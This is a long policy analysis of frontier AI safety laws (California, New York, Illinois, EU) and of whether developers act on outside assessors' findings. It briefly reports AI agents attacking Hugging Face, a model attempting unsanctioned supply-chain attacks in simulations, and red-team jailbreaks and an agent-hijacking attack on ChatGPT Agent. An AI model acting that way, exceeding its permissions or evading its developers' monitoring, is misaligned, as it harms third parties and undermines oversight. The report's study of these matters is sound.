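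Fees could add to large firms' advantage. In 2025 the state agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). AB 1405 lets the agency charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $50,000 a year. A global accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might have to cut a researcher's post. The state could avoid this by basing fees on revenue or paying part of the cost.

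Licensing could also exclude academics, journalists and members of the public who find faults that no client paid anyone to look for. AB 1405 seems to leave most of them alone, because testing a public chatbot is not an audit of a company's internal controls. The greater danger is that officials and customers will ignore evidence from anyone without a licence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most and "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Better-qualified auditors would not have fixed that, because the law limited what they would examine.

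These objections apply mainly to rules about methods and qualifications. Legislators know enough to ban job negotiations between auditors and developers during an audit, require disclosure of past work and forbid fees that depend on the result, since none of those rules requires agreement on how to test a model. California has written two of them into law, but companies could buy audits for two more years before the ban on job negotiations takes effect.

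## What laws and voluntary agreements require

California has rules for auditors but doesn't yet require frontier developers to hire one. Illinois will require them to do so starting in 2028. The European Union already expects many developers to have outsiders test their models, with two exceptions. The US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies four elements that recur in state and international rules: a safety framework, public disclosure of it, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and measures to reduce the risk. The rules differ mainly in who checks the developer's work and in the penalties for failing to comply. The three state laws put their heaviest duties, described in the table, on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million.

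| | California: SB 53 | New York: amended RAISE Act | Illinois: Public Act 104-0538 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | Presumed above 10^25; the European Commission can add others |
| What the developer must test | Catastrophic risk, under its own framework | Catastrophic risk, under its own framework | Catastrophic risk, under its own framework | Systemic risk, with up-to-date evaluations and adversarial testing |
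| What it must disclose | A framework, and a report with each new model; critical incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | The same as New York, plus the audit report | A framework and model report to the EU's AI Office; serious incidents within days |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance | Outside tests of the model for companies that sign the Code, with two exceptions |
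| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a less strict bill, SB 53, a year later. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the provisions left out of SB 53 include annual outside audits, a requirement to be able to shut a model down fully, and penalties based on computing cost.

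SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and states how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading control.

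Companies that build products on these models also benefit from the disclosures. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, advises them to review the new documents when they vet suppliers. A hospital buying a product that summarises reports could now at least read what the developer of the underlying model says about its risks.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to the National Law Review. To count as critical, an incident must involve death or injury, harm on the catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind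 both bills, called that a mistake. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably have fallen outside such a definition too, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same template, but the legislature has amended it heavily, and summaries of it differ. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, still gives the original figures, which limit the act to models with more than $100 million in computing costs and set the catastrophe threshold at 100 people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended version, which uses California's threshold of 50 people and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also notes that New York, unlike California and Illinois, has no protections for whistleblowers.

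Developers have 72 hours to report an incident under New York's law and 15 days under California's, but these deadlines apply only to events that qualify as incidents. A developer that discovers a break-in like the Medicare one might not have to report it under any of the three state laws.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act, which is binding, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges the model to be similarly capable.

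Developers of such models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must show this another way.

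The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a developer to send a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report covers the evaluations, the safeguards and the developer's reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. In addition to the developer's own tests, the chapter requires qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate the model.

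A developer can go without outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, so a company doesn't have to repeat everything for a minor update. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, though it judges for itself how much to allow. This second exception could apply often because there are so few qualified evaluators.

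The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million. The full model reports go to the AI Office and the public sees at most a summary, so outsiders may learn little about how strictly the office enforces the rules unless it fines a developer or orders a withdrawal.

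### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but law firms differ on which duties start then. The Act delays only the framework and the audit until 2028, though Davis Wright Tremaine's summary also puts the transparency and incident reports in that group. From January 2027, developers therefore have to file transparency reports and meet the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. From that date, the Act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

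A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The Act has no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this test by bringing in specialists, but the Act doesn't specify how many of the judgements the specialists should make.

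Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic, for example, could not hire Goodfire for this audit if it still holds its stake in Goodfire, although OpenAI could. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract, like the one Arthur Andersen had with Enron, would count. It also doesn't bar an auditor from negotiating a job with the developer during the audit. The auditor can also still hope to be hired again next year.

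Developers must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything they publish under the Act. They may require the auditor to read these materials on site, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Such limits protect secrets, but an auditor who can't keep copies will find it harder to defend a disputed finding months later. The right of access refers to "materials" and does not mention running the model, interviewing staff or attacking the live monitoring system, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic. An auditor might argue that checking internal controls requires some of this, but a developer could dispute it.

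The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework section of the Act
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
- the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts
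- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but generally has to describe and justify each redaction. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact that version too, so it could withhold the same passage from both the public and the state if it could justify doing so.

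Only the attorney general can sue, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow one's own framework. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of that revenue, and about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a thorough (AAL-2) audit would cost. Bad publicity would probably deter a well-known company more than the fine.

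### What a clean Illinois audit would mean

The audit tests compliance with one section of the Act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports and statements about risk. Levi and colleagues describe it more broadly than the Act does, as an audit of the Act's obligations. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor could find full compliance at a developer that had failed to report an incident on time.

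The auditor checks whether a developer followed its own rules, so a clean report does not certify that a model is safe. Suppose two companies measure how much their models help novices with harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. The first promises to hold back any model that raises the success rate by 10 percentage points or more, and the second sets its limit at 30. Both then release models that raise it by 20 points. An auditor would have to report that the first company broke its framework, but the second could get a clean report.

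The Act requires a developer to describe how it defines its thresholds and uses outside assessors, but sets no minimum for either. It could even encourage weak frameworks, because a precise promise makes it easier for an auditor to find a violation and for the attorney general to sue. Publication creates pressure for stronger frameworks, since rivals and journalists can compare them and ask why one company's limit is three times another's.

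The audit is still useful because outsiders normally cannot tell whether a developer followed its release procedure or only published it. An auditor with the unredacted records could find that managers approved a model before the tests were complete, or that the person named as responsible had no power to stop a release. Under the European rules, the Code's outside evaluators test the model itself rather than the developer's compliance. A developer subject to both regimes would have outsiders checking both, though neither regime requires the two groups to share their findings.

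### Whether 10^26 operations still marks the frontier

All three state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic used less computation than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and in many cases "considerably less", according to Kaplan.

Whether the laws cover those models depends on which stages of training are counted. The Illinois Act counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so its total could be much higher than a figure for the first stage alone. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic clarified on social media that its figure includes reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training. Anthropic and Illinois therefore seem to count the same stages.

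Training operations may be added up differently when a developer builds one model from another. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then updates it twice, using 1.5 × 10^25 each time. No single run reaches the threshold, but under the Illinois definition the second update brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the model is covered. A commenter on backslashN's post thinks that both Anthropic and OpenAI probably continue training existing models in this way. The Act doesn't address the computation a developer uses to have one model write training material for another, which the European Commission's guidelines generally count.

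Anthropic's statement concerned most of its models, so it probably still has some above the threshold. The same commenter thinks these include the Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic would then remain a frontier developer, but only for those models. It would not have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold, and the Illinois Act only encourages it to report incidents involving such a model. If a company trained all its models with less than 10^26 operations, the Act would not apply to it, even if it had revenue of $50 billion.

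The gap in the law's coverage will probably widen, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency tripled, a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would need only 10^26, the law's threshold, and a slightly smaller model would escape the law with nearly the same abilities. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can designate models below it, so the EU's rules will stay useful for longer. But a low fixed threshold eventually covers ordinary models that nobody would consider dangerous.

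As an alternative, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measures. A company would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, but warned that loss has several drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. A better legal test would probably combine a low computing threshold with a power to add or exempt models according to what they can do, which is close to what the EU has.

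### Federal testing and the White House accord

A federal order in June 2026 provided for testing of frontier models before release, but developers can legally decline. The government has not published the framework for this testing, so outsiders can't tell which abilities the testers examine, what access they get or what result would make them object to a release. Keeping the test tasks secret may be justified, but the reason for keeping the general procedure secret is less clear.

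The White House accord of 29 September covers how companies supervise themselves and has four layers: internal controls, internal checks on those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. For example, a company might have a rule that no model is released until the head of security has signed off. A separate team would check that the signatures exist, the outside auditor would examine a sample of releases, and the board committee would hear about any release that went ahead without approval.

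This structure is sensible, and banks and listed companies use similar ones. Each layer can catch a failure in the one below if its members are willing to report bad news about colleagues. But the accord doesn't define independence, as Desai complained, so the outside layer could be little more than another internal one. The Illinois Act is stricter on this point because it prohibits financial interests and requires publication. The accord has the advantage that companies can hire auditors under it well before 2028.

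A developer probably couldn't comply with the Illinois Act by following the accord, because the accord is voluntary and doesn't require audits. The Act lets companies comply through an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if it requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

### The case for "trust but verify"

The idea behind the state laws, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to implement SB 53, explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in methods that don't work, but waiting for certainty could leave people exposed to serious harm. Developers also hold much of the expertise. The report therefore argues that the state should let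 them design their own precautions, make them disclose the evidence, and give public bodies the means to check it. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, supports the law on free-market grounds, arguing that disclosure leaves more room for experiment than technical rules or approval before release. These are good arguments for a first law.

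Critics reply that SB 53 relies heavily on trust and requires little verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without strong outside checks, the state may be able to enforce the law only in egregious cases. In support, it cites the California report that preceded the law, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and gave the tobacco industry as an example of companies that distorted the evidence. The criticism is fair, because California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework only after someone notices the violation, and the developer's own employees are best placed to notice it.

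The Illinois audit partly addresses that objection, but not the objection that developers set their own standards. A state could set minimum standards even though nobody yet knows how much help with a weapon should disqualify a model. It could require developers to test safeguards on the version they release, or to monitor all their internal agents and not just those that use one recognised tool. The failures of 2026 provide enough evidence for rules like these.

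A strategy that gathers evidence first may also be too slow. The Illinois agency doesn't have to publish its first annual summary of incidents until January 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could be less than a year away. If that is even roughly right, the evidence will arrive after the decisions it was meant to inform. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that California will need to respond to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that it hears about serious incidents.

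Several of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the rules. One member of the writing group now works for Anthropic and another for California's emergency services office, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they don't weaken its argument. But the same small group of people is writing the rules, advising on them and working for the companies the rules cover.

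Businesses complain about the cost of following several laws at once. Levi and colleagues call the state laws a patchwork, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine thinks they amount to a de facto national standard. The second description seems more accurate for now, because the definitions mostly match and, where deadlines differ, a developer can meet the strictest one everywhere. The audit is the largest extra cost, but it is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

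### California's next steps and the threat of preemption

Newsom has moved towards the critics of SB 53. In September, after the year's hacking incidents, the governor ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. The resulting recommendations, which the Governor of California announced on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build its successors. Newsom accused the federal government of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse", though critics could have made the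 same charge against California's SB 53.

These are still only recommendations. On 7 December, Californian legislators introduced several bills with similar aims. One of them, AB 1, is by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote the law on registering auditors. Mowshowitz thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. SB 27 goes much further. It would limit the share of computing power that companies may use for AI research and make them wait before using new models for that research. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that Californian laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote for urgency. A bill passed in 2027 without that vote would therefore usually take effect in January 2028, when the Illinois audits also start.

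Congress could stop much of this state regulation. A bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it. Moses adds that a Justice Department litigation task force already targets California's AI laws, and Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its Act despite strong opposition from the Trump administration.

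A single federal law could be better than three state laws, particularly if it required audits and gave an agency the power to test models. But a federal law that overrode the state laws without replacing Illinois's audit requirement would remove the country's only mandatory audit before anyone had carried it out. If Congress passed the draft in mid-2027, the override would last until mid-2030, and Illinois might lose its audits for 2028 and 2029.

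## Whether developers act on what assessors find

An auditor can report that a developer broke its own rules, and a government institute can report that a jailbreak works, but usually only the developer can fix the model. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked at how developers had publicly responded to 179 findings of significant risk. They found a specific and proportionate response to only 25.

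### How the researchers counted responses

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

They then looked for adverse findings. Each had to be an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer, and had to point to a possible safety hazard under the developers' own public safety frameworks. Using those frameworks was a good choice because developers can't easily object that their critics invented the standard. Finally, the researchers applied significant-risk criteria they had set beforehand.

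| Group | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | |
| Significant-risk findings with a company response that counted | 25 | 14% of the 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 | 86% of the 179 |
| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of the 211 |
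| Adverse findings that led to binding policy action | 1 | 0.5% of the 211 |

A company response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and state explicitly what had prompted it. A general promise to improve safety would not count, nor would a fix that the researchers judged too small for the risk.

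The 154 findings without a qualifying response may therefore include some that developers did act on, so it would be a misreading to say that AI companies ignore 86% of safety findings. The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way outsiders can attribute and verify.

### Fixes that the count could miss

Sometimes the public learns of a fix from whoever found the flaw. In 2025 the security firm Radware discovered that attackers could have used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to take data from users' Gmail accounts. OpenAI told Radware that it had fixed the flaw, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. A fix like this falls outside the definition if the company leaves no public record of its own.

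A company can also announce an improvement without linking it to a finding. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said it had "significantly strengthened" its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on its blog that in simulations the same model attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both statements can be true, because a safeguard may block an action that the model attempts. But a reader can't tell from OpenAI's general statement whether the company has dealt with the institute's finding.

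Unreported fixes would have to be very common to reverse the overall result. Developers would need to have dealt with at least 65 (about 42%) of the 154 findings that have no qualifying public record of action, to have acted on more than half of all 179. Unreported fixes may be that common, but nobody has shown that they are.

Some findings may need no change to the model. An evaluator might show that a model can plan a cyberattack when the developer already restricts that ability to vetted users, or find a fault in a model that the developer is about to retire. Suppose this were true of 50 of the 154 findings that lack a qualifying response. Excluding those 50 would still leave 104 of 129 findings (81%) without one.

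The classification also involves judgement, and two careful people could disagree about whether a hazard is credible or whether a new filter is proportionate to it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a project on how companies respond to AI incidents in their stock market filings, instructs a language model to support every label with an exact quotation and to mark unclear cases as unclear. This rule is useful here because it makes mistakes easier to find, although a filing shows only what a company tells investors.

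Timing also matters, because a developer had at most about eleven weeks to respond to a finding from the end of August before the study came out.

The published findings are also an incomplete sample of what outsiders discover. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought considerable control over what evaluators may publish, citing trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its public bounty for biology jailbreaks into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. If OpenAI fixes a jailbreak that nobody publishes, neither the finding nor the fix enters the count. The response rate across all findings could be higher than 14% if developers fix most of what they hear in private, or lower if they use their control to withhold findings they don't fix.

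To separate inaction from silence, researchers would need a record of each finding from the day the developer received it.

| What the developer did | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Fixed the fault quietly | A record of the change, and a retest in which the fault appears in the old version but not the new one |
| Decided that existing safeguards were enough | A dated decision with reasons, and a test of those safeguards |
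| Rejected the finding | A written reply, with the developer's attempt to reproduce the result |
| Did nothing | No decision on file, and a retest in which the fault is still there |

Assessors with employee-like access could check a random sample of the 154 in this way without publishing trade secrets. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies discuss AI, recommends that companies themselves disclose which AI risks they face and which mitigations address them. It found that 85% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Outsiders will struggle to match safeguards to risks that a company has never acknowledged.

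### Findings that led to fixes

Some responses are well documented. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two vulnerabilities that it at first thought were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. CAISI then combined them with a hijacking attack on the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

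The UK institute worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 it looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it models with some guardrails removed, prototypes, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. The institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two met roughly every week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

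The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to retrain its classifiers. OpenAI reports that, by the end, the institute believed developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker. This is good evidence that outside testing can reduce a risk, because the same people tested the safeguards before and after the changes. OpenAI does not say how many of the reports it fully resolved.

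The process worked less well with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The institute found a universal jailbreak for harmful cyber requests in six hours of expert work. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In response, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times before release, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of whether it worked. OpenAI said its external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that this version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, as Transformer reported.

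According to OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, when someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, mitigates it and retests. This routine is sensible, but it lacks a retest by the person who reported the jailbreak.

OpenAI could repair all of these faults without giving up the product. The same is true of the monitoring bug METR found at Anthropic, which the company fixed within a day. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would be a much harder test of a developer's willingness to act. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November 2026 was costly, but the company did not present it as a response to an outside assessor's finding.

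### Whether assurance lends false credibility

Assurance could make matters worse if it reassures people without changing what developers do. A developer might invite outsiders to test a model, announce that they did so, and then release the model unchanged on the date it had already chosen. Customers and legislators may worry less, although the model is as dangerous as before. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists trust as one purpose of such testing, alongside validating safety claims and finding blind spots.

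Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree widely about how likely this is and how to make powerful systems safe. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this uncertainty calls for caution, so companies should have to show that their systems are safe. It argues that evaluation regimes shift this burden away from companies, because a company can carry on if an evaluator looks for a dangerous ability and fails to find it, even though the evaluator may have missed it.

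*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers, in their own reports, often publish strong results on dangerous tasks without explaining why those results show that the model is safe. An outside test adds little if the developer still concludes that the model is safe without explaining how the test result supports that conclusion.

Defenders of assurance can reply that an evaluator informs people even when it can't block a release. Without the UK institute, outsiders would not have known that GPT-5.5's safeguards had failed after six hours, or that the institute could not verify the repair. The institute's report helps a bank decide whether to buy the product and a legislator decide whether voluntary testing is enough. A developer that expects such a report also has a reason to fix faults before publication.

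The record could also matter in court. In a negligence case, a judge or jury typically considers whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the company took reasonable care. If an attacker uses a jailbreak months after an assessor reported it, the company would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The victim would still have to prove that the jailbreak caused the harm. Developers who fear such cases may commission fewer tests or insist on confidentiality, which would weaken the record that victims would rely on.

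This reply is convincing for detailed public findings but much less so for an announcement that "external experts tested the model". The low rate of public responses supports the critics' suspicion that findings often change little, but it doesn't show that assurance has increased risk. That would require evidence that, without the evaluators, developers would have released fewer dangerous models or faced stricter rules.

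### Follow-up powers in other industries

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with established bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make developers respond more consistently.

American regulators in other industries can compel companies to act on safety problems. The Food and Drug Administration can order a recall of dangerous food if the company refuses to recall it. The nuclear regulator can require a plant's operator to explain in writing how and when it will correct a violation. The aviation regulator can forbid airlines to fly an aircraft until they repair it, and bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice.

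The FDA's inspections of drug factories show how such powers fit together:

1. Inspectors visit the factory and give its managers a written list of possible violations, such as contaminated equipment or missing test records.
2. The company has 15 working days to reply if it wants the FDA to consider its answer before deciding whether to send a warning letter. A good reply explains the cause of each problem, includes evidence of what the company has already corrected, and gives dates for the rest.
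3. The FDA decides whether the problems are minor enough for the company to correct voluntarily or serious enough for official action.
4. In a serious case, it can send a warning letter, which it publishes, and ask for another reply within 15 working days.
5. The FDA checks the corrections, often by inspecting the factory again. If it is satisfied, it can issue a letter that closes the case.
6. If the company doesn't correct the problems, the FDA can refuse to approve new drugs from the factory. It can also ask a court to seize products or stop production.

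The process can take months or years, and a company can still hide problems from inspectors. But at each stage someone has to decide whether the matter is closed. Most outside assessors of frontier models have no comparable way to pursue a finding.

| Power | Drug factory | Outside finding about a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to respond | A company that ignores the FDA risks official action | No general duty to answer the assessor |
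| Deadline | 15 working days for a reply | Whatever the assessor and developer agree, if anything |
| Retesting | The FDA can inspect again | Depends on access to the repaired version |
| Escalation | Refused approvals, seizure or a court order | The assessor may publish if its contract allows; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

The US government can't by itself ensure that developers act on what assessors find. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the government has no specific authority to block a model's deployment and no concrete thresholds for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused a White House request, though this would have somewhat harmed its relationship with the administration. In Illinois, auditors will have to recommend remedies when a developer departs from its framework, but their first audits are more than a year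 away.

Researchers have proposed ways to add the missing steps. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes requiring companies to document their corrective actions and send the record to both the assessor and the public body that oversees assessors. The assessor would then retest the product in the settings where people use it and check whether the correction had caused problems elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded assessors recommend how long a developer should have to address a concern, and later judge whether it has done so. They warn that extra demands may make developers less willing to take part voluntarily.

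According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an AI industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. That authority can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, but its power rests on federal law, and a government regulator supervises it. An AI body that developers could leave whenever they disliked a finding would have much less influence.

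Requiring developers to reply to assessors' findings would be a modest start. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't order anyone to change anything. The transport department must, however, answer the board's safety recommendations to it within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. The same rule for frontier models would have required OpenAI to answer the GPT-5.5 finding in writing, though assessors would have needed a separate right of access to retest the model. The workload looks manageable, since the 179 significant findings came from 42 months of reports, or about four a month for the whole industry.
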